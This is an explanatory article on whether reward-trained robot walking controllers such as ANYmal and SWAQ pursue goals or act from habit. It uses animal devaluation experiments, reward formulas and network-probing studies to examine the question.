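# Reward-trained controllers as goal-directed agents or stimulus-response machines

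## Where reward acts, and how to test whether a system has a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use it to make controllers for machines that walk, climb, fly and handle objects. They usually train the controller in a simulator, then copy it onto a physical robot and stop training it.

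A robot walking across a field may owe nearly every detail of its gait to a score for walking well that was used in training, but nothing on board computes that score, and the robot never receives it. Its engineers could delete the scoring formula and the robot would walk exactly as before. The robot might be pursuing what the formula rewarded, pursuing some other goal, or only responding to its sensors in the way that training shaped it to. Which of these is true depends partly on what "goal" means. The rest is a factual question about the robot, and it can be tested with an experiment that psychologists had developed by 1981 to answer much the same question about rats pressing levers.

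### What happens during training

A controller of this kind works in short steps, often dozens per second. At each step it receives an *observation*, a list of numbers that for a walking robot might include the angle of each joint, the tilt of the body and the speed an operator has requested. It then outputs an *action*, such as a target position for each motor. The *policy* is the trained mapping from the current observation, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, to an action. In practice it is a neural network whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights.

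The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step during training. Engineers write it by hand. For walking, it might add points for moving at the requested speed and take points away for falling over or straining the motors. Since a step can look fine and still lead to a fall a second later, training algorithms work with the *return*, which adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and counts later ones for less:

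G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The training objective is to raise the average return.

The simplest method that trains a policy directly is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy runs for a while, the algorithm notes what it did and what return followed, and then for each step it changes the weights θ like this:

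θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o. The term ∇ ln π(a | o) is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely on the same observation. The engineer picks α, a small step size. The return G sets the size and direction of the change. A high return makes the action much more likely, a return of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

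Suppose a policy has two actions, with weights h₁ and h₂, and picks the first with probability exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂)). Both weights start at zero, so each action has a 50% chance. The policy picks the first action, and the payoff is 1. With a step size of 0.1, h₁ goes up by 0.05 and h₂ goes down by 0.05, which raises the chance of picking the first action from 50% to about 52.5%. A payoff of 0.5 would have raised it to about 51.2%.

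Training uses reward in the rule that changes the weights. Reward is not an input to the policy π, which takes an observation and returns probabilities for actions. Engineers sometimes give a policy past rewards as an extra observation, but walking robots normally do without them. After training, the rule no longer runs, and π goes onto the robot. Some AI safety researchers have concluded from this that reward is not what a trained system optimizes.

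REINFORCE learns slowly because a good return may be due more to luck than to the action. Most current methods add a *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return from a given situation. The update then uses the difference between the actual return and the estimate, so an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. Only the critic is designed to estimate future reward, and engineers usually discard it before deployment.

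All this is *model-free* training, which adjusts the policy from experience without giving it a planner or a model of the world. Whether a network trained this way could develop something like a planner internally is a separate, empirical question.

The last step is *sim-to-real transfer*, which means training in simulation and then running the policy on a physical robot. Simulated robots don't break, and thousands of them can practise in parallel. A simulator also provides exact values for quantities such as the body's velocity, which the reward function can use. A physical robot may have no sensor that measures these quantities, in which case it could not calculate its own reward even if it had the reward function installed.

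### What "its goal" can mean

Someone who says that a walking robot's goal is to move at the requested speed without falling may mean the training objective, the quantity that training was set up to increase. In that sense, the claim describes how the robot was trained and what its engineers intended. It would be equally true if the policy had learned nothing and the robot could not walk.

The speaker may instead mean a goal that an observer ascribes to the system because it predicts the system's behaviour. If the robot is shoved, it takes a quick step sideways and then resumes its course. An observer who assumes its goal is to stay upright and on course will predict this correctly without knowing how the robot works inside. Such a goal need not match the training objective. Suppose a robot was rewarded for reaching a flag in a simulator where the flag always stood at the east end of the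 arena. If the flag is then placed at the west end, the robot may still walk east. In that case, "go east" describes its behaviour better than "reach the flag", even though it was rewarded for reaching the flag.

In the most demanding sense, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome and uses it to choose actions at run time, when the trained system operates with its weights fixed. A conventional chess program does this by generating positions that its moves could lead to, evaluating them, and playing the move that leads to the best one. A stimulus-response controller's actions follow from its inputs and internal state, with no intermediate step that evaluates an outcome.

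A list of a machine's inputs doesn't always show whether it is a goal-directed agent or a stimulus-response machine. For example, the walking robot's policy receives the requested speed as a number. The network might compare that number with a prediction of how fast various movements would carry the robot. The number could equally be one more stimulus that changes the gait, much as the position of an accelerator pedal changes how an engine runs.

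Two larger debates depend on this difference. Much of AI theory describes systems as rational agents, which take the action they expect to do best by some measure of success, given what they know. If a controller evaluates nothing at run time, this description may still predict its behaviour while being wrong about how it works. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It supports the fear that a very capable system might skilfully pursue something worthless or harmful. How far that fear applies to systems trained by reward depends on what sort of goals, if any, the training gives them.

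### Habit and goal-directed action

Psychologists argued over a version of this question for much of the twentieth century. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), the dominant view in the first half of the century was that learning ties stimuli to responses. A common comparison was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing lines. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, thought this account was far too limited and proposed that the animals form a map of their surroundings. His evidence included rats that had explored a maze without finding food there. When food later appeared, they learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze, so they had learned something without any reward.

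In a related experiment, thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. The experimenters later deprived them all of salt and let them press the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats trained with the sodium solution pressed more than the rats trained with water, even though they had not needed salt during training. They had evidently learned what the lever produced and could use that knowledge when their needs changed.

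These disputes led to a definition. In Dolan and Dayan's version, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the relation between an action and its consequences, and if the animal wants the outcome when it chooses. Habitual behaviour has been reinforced by past reward and does not depend on what the outcome is worth now. Anthony Dickinson, the Cambridge psychologist who did most to clarify the distinction, described habits in 1985 as behaviour "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus". *Motivational control of habits*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, still uses that phrase as its definition.

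Dickinson based his account of habit on Edward Thorndike's much older law of effect. In his wording, given in Butterfill's (2022) lecture notes *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, a rewarding outcome strengthens the connection between an action and the stimuli present when the animal acts, so that those stimuli later bring out the action. REINFORCE is very similar, since a reward makes an action more likely given an observation and then plays no further part. But the similarity is in the learning rule. After millions of such updates, what a deep network computes between observation and action could be much more than a reflex, and the learning rule alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

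A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because reward has tied the sight of the box to pressing, or because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants food. The rat presses in either case, so watching it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An experimenter has to change how much the rat values the food and leave everything else the same.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in another. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and gave the control rats an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance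 of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method, which was to inject the rats with lithium chloride after they ate, making them ill. Several such pairings were enough to put the rats off the pellets.

Then the rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing. In both experiments, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats averse to the free food.

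Every rat had come to dislike one familiar food, so a general loss of appetite or a bad memory of the injections could not explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The more important control was testing the rats without food, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat might have tasted one, disliked it and learned to press less, which a purely habitual animal could also do. But no rat ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked, so to press less, it had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the food.

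In his 1985 paper Dickinson concluded that the laboratory rat "fits the teleological model", meaning that knowledge of the link between action and goal controls the pressing. But in a later remark, quoted in Butterfill's lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, he said that some pressing survived the devaluation and seemed independent of the food's current value, and that he and Adams had suspected it was habitual. The usual reading now is that two processes, one habitual and one goal-directed, can drive the same action, and both may contribute to a given press.

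More training can make behavior less sensitive to the value of its reward. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarizes a 1982 follow-up by Adams in which some rats earned 100 food rewards by pressing and others earned 500 before the food was devalued. The rats that had earned 100 then pressed less, while those that had earned 500 pressed just as much whether or not their food had been devalued. This is the standard account of how a habit forms, but it may not apply directly to robot policies, which train for millions of steps.

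In later work, Klossek and colleagues report that rats stay sensitive to the value of the outcome, despite very long training, if they can choose between two actions that lead to different foods. They found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched icons on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. The researchers then made one cartoon boring by showing it repeatedly. Children who had trained with both icons on screen preferred the icon for the other cartoon. Children who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference, although they had seen about as many clips of each cartoon.

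The predictability of the reward also affects whether a habit forms. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a tone sounded, and only in about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and over 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, whereas about 360 rewards can produce a habit in the more usual set-up. When every tone brought a reward, habit appeared. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. Habits can also revert to goal-directed control, for instance after a surprising reward or a change of surroundings. So the amount of reward-based training does not by itself determine which kind of control an animal ends up with.

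The devaluation test distinguishes between rats that press a lever in the same way for different internal reasons, and studies of brain damage provide evidence that this difference is real. Dolan and Dayan describe work on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part stay goal-directed even after extended training, while damage to the dorsomedial part makes habits appear early.

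### The same test as arithmetic

Psychologists and computer scientists have since translated the contrast into the terms of reinforcement learning, and the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), devotes a section to it. Goal-directed control corresponds to model-based methods, which use an internal model of the environment to work out where actions lead and what the results are worth. Habit corresponds to model-free methods, which rely on a stored summary of past rewards. Some researchers doubt that the two pairs line up so neatly. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes the rat experiment in reinforcement learning terms. Pressing the lever and then visiting the food tray earns a reward of 1, and doing only one of these, or both in the wrong order, earns 0. Pairing the food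 with poison changes the reward of 1 to −1.

In the two-action example from earlier, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0.5. Training stops when the policy picks the first action 95% of the time, so its average reward per choice is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Now suppose the first action's reward drops to 0 while the weights stay frozen. The policy's inputs have not changed, so it still picks the first action 95% of the time, and its average reward falls to 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A planner that looks up the current rewards before it acts switches to the second action at once and gets 0.5 per choice.

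| System | Average payoff before the change | Average payoff after | Does its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.975 | 0.025 | No |
| Planner with the new payoffs | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, at once |
| Planner with the old payoffs | 1 | 0 | No |

Further training would correct the frozen policy, but slowly. Under REINFORCE, a payoff of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, so the 95% of choices that go to the first action have no effect. The first correction comes only when the policy picks the second action, which takes 20 choices on average. With a step size of 0.1, returning to even odds takes roughly 250 choices. Given enough feedback, the policy and the planner would both favour the second action, and an experimenter who looked only then could not tell them apart. The test must therefore come before any new learning.

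### When the change never reaches the system

The planner in the last row of the table evaluates outcomes before every choice, but it has no information about the new payoff and gets no feedback during the test. It picks the first action every time and does slightly worse than the frozen policy. An observer who saw only its behaviour would mistake it for a system that acts from habit.

The same thing happens with animals. Balleine and colleagues report that after a single pairing of sugar solution with illness, rats in several studies kept pressing as before until they tasted the sugar again and found that they now disliked it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats responded less even without a second tasting. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to get the sugar by performing two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever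 or the reverse. After one bout of illness, the rats performed less of the second action, which was closer to the reward, but only those that had tasted the sugar again also performed less of the first. A rat that keeps working for the sugar may therefore be goal-directed but not yet have learned that it now dislikes the taste.

People, too, may keep working for an outcome because they have not fully registered that its value has dropped. In earlier experiments, volunteers pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full of it. Many kept pressing for that snack, and some researchers concluded that a single day's practice had formed a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money, and after training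 announced that gold would now reduce the player's earnings. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly pressed less for the devalued outcome. The other 36 adjusted less and rated that outcome as more pleasant than the rest did, which suggests that the announcement had not fully devalued it for them. The team found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from two of the snack experiments, where people whose liking for the food had dropped less also changed their pressing less. The correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably doesn't fully explain why people kept pressing. Even so, experimenters can't safely infer a habit from unchanged behavior unless they have checked that the person now values the outcome less.

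Rewriting the reward function after training usually changes nothing in a robot policy's inputs, so the policy can't respond. This test shows that the policy does not use its reward function at run time, which engineers could also learn by inspecting its inputs. The test cannot rule out that the network represents some other outcome, such as where a foot will land or whether the body will stay upright, and selects movements based on it.

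Passing the test would not be enough to show that a system has a goal. Suppose engineers include the current payoffs in a network's observations and vary them throughout training. The network will learn to pick whichever action has the larger number beside it, and when a payoff drops it will switch as promptly as the planner does. It may be evaluating outcomes, or it may have learned a direct mapping from the numbers to the action, which would make it a stimulus-response controller whose stimulus includes the payoffs. The 1981 rats are more convincing because nothing in their training could have taught them the right response directly. A fair test for a machine would likewise have to change what some outcome is worth, or what an action leads to, in a way that the machine can detect but was never trained on. Where no such test is possible, the alternative is to look inside the network for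 a representation of the outcome.

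## ANYmal, a blind walking robot trained in two stages

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that weighs about 44 kg. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) gave it a neural-network controller for crossing rough ground without cameras or other terrain sensors. They trained the network only in simulation, on rigid hills, steps and stairs. The physical robot then handled mud, snow, undergrowth, loose rubble and running water with no adjustments to the controller between sites. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

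This controller is slower than newer ones and can't see where it is going, but it is unusually well documented, from the reward formula to the size of each layer. The team also tried to find out what the network was doing internally.

### A teacher with a view of the ground

When the team trained a blind network directly by reinforcement learning, it failed to learn to balance and walk, so they split the training into two stages. They first trained a *teacher*, a network that existed only in the simulator and received *privileged information*, meaning facts available in the simulator that the deployed robot cannot sense. This information consisted of 71 numbers, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction under each foot, which parts of the legs were touching something, and any outside force pushing on the body. Part of the teacher turned these into an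 internal code of 64 numbers, which the remaining layers combined with measurements of the robot's own body to produce an action.

Reward trained the teacher. The formula adds up seven terms:

| Term | Weight | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.05 | Speed in the commanded direction, with full marks from 0.6 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | Rate of turn in the commanded direction |
| Steady body | 0.04 | Little sideways drift, rolling or pitching |
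| Foot clearance | 0.01 | Share of swinging feet that are higher than the ground around them |
| Body collisions | 0.02 | Penalty for each contact by a part other than a foot |
| Smooth foot targets | 0.025 | Penalty for jerky changes in where the feet should go |
| Motor effort | 0.00002 | Penalty for total torque at the joints |

Below 0.6 m/s, the forward-speed term is exp(−2(v − 0.6)²), where v is the speed in the commanded direction. It equals 1 at 0.6 m/s, about 0.84 at half that speed, and about 0.49 for a robot that stands still when told to walk. The reward has no term for falling or for reaching a destination. However, a fall ended the simulated episode early, so the teacher lost any reward it would have received afterwards.

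The simulator also adjusted the terrain as the teacher improved, favouring ground the teacher could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. Teachers trained on randomly chosen terrain did noticeably worse.

### A student that copies the teacher

The *student* is the network that runs on the robot. It receives:

- the commanded direction and whether to turn left, turn right or neither, but no target speed
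- the direction of gravity and the body's velocity and rate of rotation, which software estimates from inertial sensors and leg movements
- the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, with some very recent joint errors and foot targets
- the point that each leg has reached in its stepping cycle
- a history of most of these measurements over the past two seconds, in 100 snapshots

The controller outputs 16 numbers, which adjust the timing of the four legs and the position of the four feet. It does not receive the reward as an input, and the reward's foot-clearance term depends on ground heights that the robot cannot sense.

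The student learned by imitation. It controlled a simulated robot, and at every step the teacher worked out what it would have done in the same situation. The training algorithm then reduced this error:

L = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's code − student's code)²

The second part trains the student to use measurements of its own body to reconstruct the code that the teacher computed from privileged information. Students trained only to copy the teacher's actions did about as well on slopes but worse on steps.

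Reward doesn't appear in this formula, so it never directly updated the network that runs on the robot. It shaped that network indirectly, through both the teacher's example and weights copied from the teacher. Lee and colleagues copied the teacher's final layers, which turn the code and the body measurements into an action, into the student. Going by the published layer sizes, these layers hold more than half of the student's roughly 158,000 weights. Only the part that processes the two-second history started from scratch and learned purely by imitation.

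If the student's goal is its training objective, its goal was to match the teacher, and walking served that goal only because the teacher walked. If the teacher had learned to limp, a student that matched it perfectly would limp too. The imitation objective affects what behaviour the training can produce, but it doesn't settle whether a system trained this way counts as an agent.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a corridor that has a goal at one end, left or right with equal odds. The teacher can see the goal and heads straight for it. A student that sees only one square ahead can't tell which way the teacher would go, so it learns the average of the two and steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. Training on reward would favour walking to one end to look, then turning back if the goal is not there. The teacher never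 demonstrates this because it can already see the goal. Vuorio, Fellows and Lu (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, argue more generally that an expert who sees everything does not demonstrate how to gather information.

ANYmal's teacher likewise had no reason to tap the ground with a foot before putting weight on it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a sighted successor with the same two-stage method, and they mention that a future version might probe uncertain ground with a foot.

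### The parts that engineers wrote by hand

Some of the walking comes from ordinary code. Each leg has a clock that normally runs at 1.25 cycles per second. The foot stands for half of each cycle and swings for the other half. During the swing, a fixed curve raises the foot's target position by 20 cm and lowers it again. With sensible settings, this code can make a four-legged robot step in place without any neural network.

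The network speeds up or slows down each clock and shifts each foot's target. Inverse kinematics then calculates the joint angles that would put each foot at its target, and a simple feedback controller at each joint drives the motor towards the calculated angle.

Another piece of code switches between standing and walking. When a "stop" command has lasted half a second, this code halts the clocks and the robot stands still. The clocks restart when a new direction arrives or when the body moves faster than 0.3 m/s. So if someone shoves the standing robot hard enough, it starts stepping because its speed has crossed a hand-written threshold, not because of a goal of staying upright. The network then adjusts the steps.

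### The foot-trapping reflex

The robot's behaviour looks most like purposeful problem-solving when a foot catches on a step. The team drove the robot at a step 16.8 cm high. On flat ground the left front foot rises at most 12.9 cm, so it hit the step. On its next swing it rose as high as 22.5 cm and cleared the edge. The right front foot's peak height increased from 13.6 cm to 18.5 cm. Once the front legs were on the step, the hind feet also rose higher than usual, to about 16 cm each.

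Conventional controllers often script such a reaction as a rule that fires when a foot sensor detects contact. Lee and colleagues wrote no such rule, and their controller also reacts when the obstacle hits the middle of the shin, which a foot sensor would miss. They say that such reflexes "were not specified in any way during training". That is true of the reaction itself, but the reward included a term for lifting the feet above the surrounding ground, and the engineers put steps in the training terrain partly so that feet would get caught.

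The reaction depends on memory. The team calculated how sensitive the commanded foot height was to each measurement in the network's history. In the trial they analyzed, the foot hit the step at about 2.1 seconds. At 3.4 seconds, the height command still depended strongly on the left front leg's joint measurements from the moment of impact.

They also trained versions of the student with memories ranging from 20 milliseconds to two seconds. Memory length made little difference on smooth slopes but a large difference on steps, where the versions with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. When a steady 50-newton force pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, the version with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than the version with 20 milliseconds.

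In another test, the team strapped a 10 kg load to the robot, 22.7% of its weight. They had never simulated a load like this, but the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm and kept within 10 degrees of the commanded heading. The team's earlier controller, which uses a model of the robot to optimize its motion as it walks, could not climb any step with the load. So the system that explicitly compared possible movements at run time persisted less. Persistence is therefore poor evidence here of what goes on inside the controller, although it is a common sign of a goal in everyday life.

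The load is nearly a fair test of goal-directed control because it changes the effects of the robot's movements. But training had included random forces on the body, so the network may have responded to the weight as it had learned to respond to those forces.

### Reflex or estimate of the ground?

To test what the student's internal code contained about its surroundings, Lee and colleagues froze the student's weights and trained a second network, a *decoder*, to recover the privileged information from that code. When the front foot hit the step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height ahead rose, and so did its uncertainty. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction fell as soon as a foot slipped. It recovered about two seconds, the length of the network's memory, after the robot returned to normal ground. Under the 10 kg load, the decoder estimated a downward force. Lee and colleagues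 took these results as a strong sign that the network builds an internal representation of the environment and uses it to make decisions.

The first half of that claim is well supported, though not very surprising, because training explicitly pushed the student's code to match one the teacher computed from the terrain. The decoder also received the robot's current body measurements, so some of what it recovered may have come from those. The second half needs more evidence, since information can be present in a network without affecting its output. The sensitivity analysis shows that the remembered collision affects the foot, and students that didn't have to match the teacher's code were worse on steps. Both findings suggest that the estimate matters for walking, but neither isolates its effect. Probing studies from 2026 examine this question further in other walking networks.

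Human reflexes can be more complex than a fixed twitch, so "reflex" could still describe the network's behavior even if it does use an estimate of the ground. According to *Erosion of Stumble Correction Evoked with Superficial Peroneal Nerve Stimulation*, a knock on the top of a walking person's foot makes the knee bend more during the swing, which lifts the foot over the obstacle. An electrical pulse to a nerve at the ankle produces the same correction without an obstacle. The response also changes form during the swing. It is well suited to avoiding a fall, and physiologists can describe it without supposing that the leg compares outcomes.

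An estimate of the ground is also not a goal, because it represents the current situation, not a possible outcome. The team used the decoder to look for terrain, contact, friction and outside forces, but not for predictions of where a foot would land or whether the body would tip over. Everything they found, including the memory, is compatible with a stimulus-response controller. That seems the better description of this robot on present evidence, though they did not test for the alternative.

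### Walking off a cliff

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of walking blind: "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." This does not prove that the robot has no goal of staying upright, because it has no sensor that could reveal the drop before a foot goes over the edge. A blindfolded person who wanted to live would also walk off a cliff if told that the way was clear. The remark is therefore weak evidence about self-preservation, which many AI safety researchers expect of systems that pursue almost any long-term goal.

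The sighted controller that Miki and colleagues built is a better case because it receives a map of the terrain and can detect the danger. It hesitated in front of steps higher than 32 cm despite a command to walk forward. According to the team, it had learned that such steps are at or beyond the robot's physical limits and likely to incur a high penalty. The controller might be estimating that penalty as it approaches, or penalties during training might have taught it to slow down whenever it sees a tall step, and the hesitation alone doesn't show which. The same robot might still step off a narrow cliff, because the edge hides the drop from its sensors and the controller treats the missing part of the map as continuous ground.

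Engineers can also add the missing safety check as a separate module. *VOCALoco* (Wu et al., 2025) gave ANYmal a module that predicts whether the terrain ahead is passable and stops the robot if it is not. In simulation, a standard walking policy without this module kept following the requested velocity on stairs that were too high for it, until the robot got stuck or crashed. In the modified system, it is the added module that evaluates an outcome before the robot moves and overrides the command.

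### How newer controllers differ

Many walking controllers from 2025 and 2026 use depth cameras, and the deployed network is often trained directly on reward. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning on depth images and body-sensor readings, with no teacher to copy. In *TAR*, Mousa, Karavis and colleagues (2025) trained a blind four-legged robot's action network on reward and used a privileged teacher only to shape the robot's internal representation. But imitation is still used. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) report that ANYbotics, which develops ANYmal, uses teacher-student training for the production policies it deploys.

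Some teams train a network first by imitation and then on reward, which makes it possible to see what reward adds. In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) trained one ANYmal network to copy nine specialists, each for one kind of terrain, and then trained the copy further on reward. The specialists had nearly perfect maps of the ground, while the copy had four depth cameras. After imitation alone, the copy succeeded about 10% less often than the specialists. After the further training, it did about 3% better than the specialists.

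Training on reward also changed the robot's behaviour. The climbing specialist had learned to stop right in front of a box before climbing it, and the copy did the same, although its cameras could not see the top from there. After training on reward, the robot stopped further back and tilted its body so that the top came into view before a leg touched it. None of the specialists had needed to do this. The robot may have learned it as a response to the sight of a box, but copying the specialists did not produce that response.

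## What probes find inside the networks that walk

ANYmal's student network never received its reward, and its makers used a decoder to look only for facts about the ground and the forces on the body. A walking policy might still represent its reward, because a network can work out a quantity that it isn't given. A walking robot's reward function combines physical quantities such as speed and tilt, so a network might represent some of these even if it never adds them up. Researchers can look for them with a *probe*, a small model that they fit to a network's activations to see what information it can recover from them.

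### A blind humanoid trained directly on reward

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some unusually detailed probes of a walking network. Its controller, SWAQ, climbs stairs without cameras on two robots, a humanoid and the four-legged Unitree Go1. SWAQ's network learned directly from reward in one stage, unlike ANYmal's student, which copied a teacher. Training it on 4,096 simulated robots at once took just under three hours on a single graphics card.

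The humanoid's network receives 50 numbers, 50 times a second:

- the body's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity
- the commanded velocity (forwards, sideways and turning)
- the position and speed of each of 13 joints
- the network's own previous action
- a clock signal that marks the point in the stepping cycle

The list does not include how fast the body is actually moving over the ground, or anything about the terrain.

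The reward function has 19 terms. These are the main ones:

| Term | Weight | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 5 | Match between actual and commanded velocity |
| Turning | 5 | Match between actual and commanded rate of turn |
| Swing force | −5 | Force on a foot that should be in the air |
| Stance movement | −5 | Sliding of a foot that should be planted |
| Tilt | −5 | Body not level |
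| Termination | −200 | Episode ends early, for instance in a fall |
| Torque | −0.00001 | Effort at the joints |

The terms use different units, so a larger weight doesn't always mean a larger effect. Pan and colleagues count only the first two terms as the task. The robot could not calculate the whole sum from its inputs, because several terms depend on contact forces or ground heights.

The network begins with a 256-unit LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its output passes through a shared layer of 256 units, then two more hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which lead to the joint targets. During training, an extra branch called the reconstruction head takes the shared layer's output and predicts 107 numbers about the next step: the body's velocity, a noise-free version of the 50 observations, and the height of the ground at 54 points. Training reduces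 the error in these predictions while raising the reward, which pushes the memory and the shared layer to hold information about speed and terrain. The predictions never feed into the actions. Before deployment, the engineers remove the reconstruction head, and with it about 16% of the weights.

### What the last layer holds

Pan and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted linear probes to successive layers, then tested the probes in simulated environments not used for fitting. They scored each probe by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The last hidden layer matters most here because it comes directly before the action. The reconstruction error does not directly adjust that layer's weights.

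| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the network's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Body rotation | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |

An R² of 0.76 means that the typical error in the decoded velocity is about half the normal spread of velocities. The estimate is rough, but the network's inputs include no direct measurement of this velocity, so it must have inferred it from the movements of the joints and body.

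The last layer matches the network's own reconstructions better than the true values, especially for terrain. A blind robot can't detect a stair before touching it, so the network can only hold an estimate that contains errors.

The team followed this estimate as a simulated humanoid walked into a stair. When the left foot struck the first riser, the estimated slope rose to 0.175 radians (10 degrees), though the true slope was about 0.3 (17 degrees). The right foot then bumped the stair repeatedly, and the estimate kept rising, passing 0.5 radians (29 degrees) after 0.42 seconds. Once the left foot had settled on the first step, about a second after the collision, the estimate moved back towards the correct value. The network received no data on contact forces, so these changes came from the effects of the collisions on the humanoid's joints and body.

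Pan and colleagues also used the reconstruction head to look ahead, feeding its predicted observations back into the network in place of real ones for 50 steps, or one second. In the middle of a steady climb, the imagined robot kept climbing with alternating legs. Just after the first collision, it ended up badly unbalanced, although the team says this does not predict a real fall, since errors build up over the 50 steps. The training setup could therefore simulate a short stretch of the future, but the robot does not, because the reconstruction head is no longer there.

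### The velocity term and the thermostat

The largest positive terms in SWAQ's reward are for matching the command. Pan and colleagues describe the velocity term as exponential without printing the formula, but controllers like this commonly use

r = 5 · exp(−(v − c)² / 0.25)

where v is the actual velocity and c is the commanded velocity, in metres per second. Suppose the command is 0.8. A robot moving at 0.8 scores the full 5 points, one moving at 0.6 scores about 4.3, and one standing still scores about 0.4.

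The network receives c, and a probe can recover v from the layer just before the action, so the network has both inputs to this reward term. Its information about the inputs to the turning term is less complete, since the probe for body rotation reached only 0.46. The published probes do not show that the network calculates r, or even the difference between v and c.

When an operator lowers the command c from 0.8 to 0.4, the robot's gait changes at once. This also changes what the reward function would favour, because the formula includes c, and the robot would now score only about 2.6 at 0.8 m/s. In this one respect, the robot responds to a change in its reward function without retraining. Multiplying the torque penalty by a thousand would not change the robot's behaviour unless it were retrained.

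A thermostat works in much the same way. It responds when its owner changes the target temperature, or set point, but it can't save fuel in response to news that fuel has become expensive. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding text of cybernetics, that machines of this general type can have purposes. They called purposeful behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, meaning that the system's remaining distance from its goal determines what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target is an example. They considered prediction, as when a cat runs to where a mouse is going to be, a more advanced form of such behaviour and not a requirement.

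Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action also requires knowledge of what the action leads to. If someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal starts an air conditioner, the thermostat will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. It compares the present temperature with the set point, but it doesn't compare the results of heating and not heating.

SWAQ could have a purpose in the cybernetic sense, though the probes don't establish this. The network may compare its estimate of velocity with the command and push harder when the robot is too slow. Or the command may work like an accelerator pedal, while the velocity estimate only helps with balance. An experimenter could tell these apart by raising the network's internal velocity estimate while the robot walks at the commanded speed. If the network compares the estimate with the command, the robot should slow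 down. Pan and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

Even if the robot did slow down, its set point would be a modest kind of goal. The operator supplies it, and training varied it throughout, so the network was trained to respond promptly to new commands and changing the command is not a fair devaluation test.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

As with ANYmal's decoder, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found this in three language models working as agents, which had to cross small grid mazes while seeing only the cells next to them. A linear probe read from their activations which move was best, measured by remaining distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened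 in less than 2% of positions.

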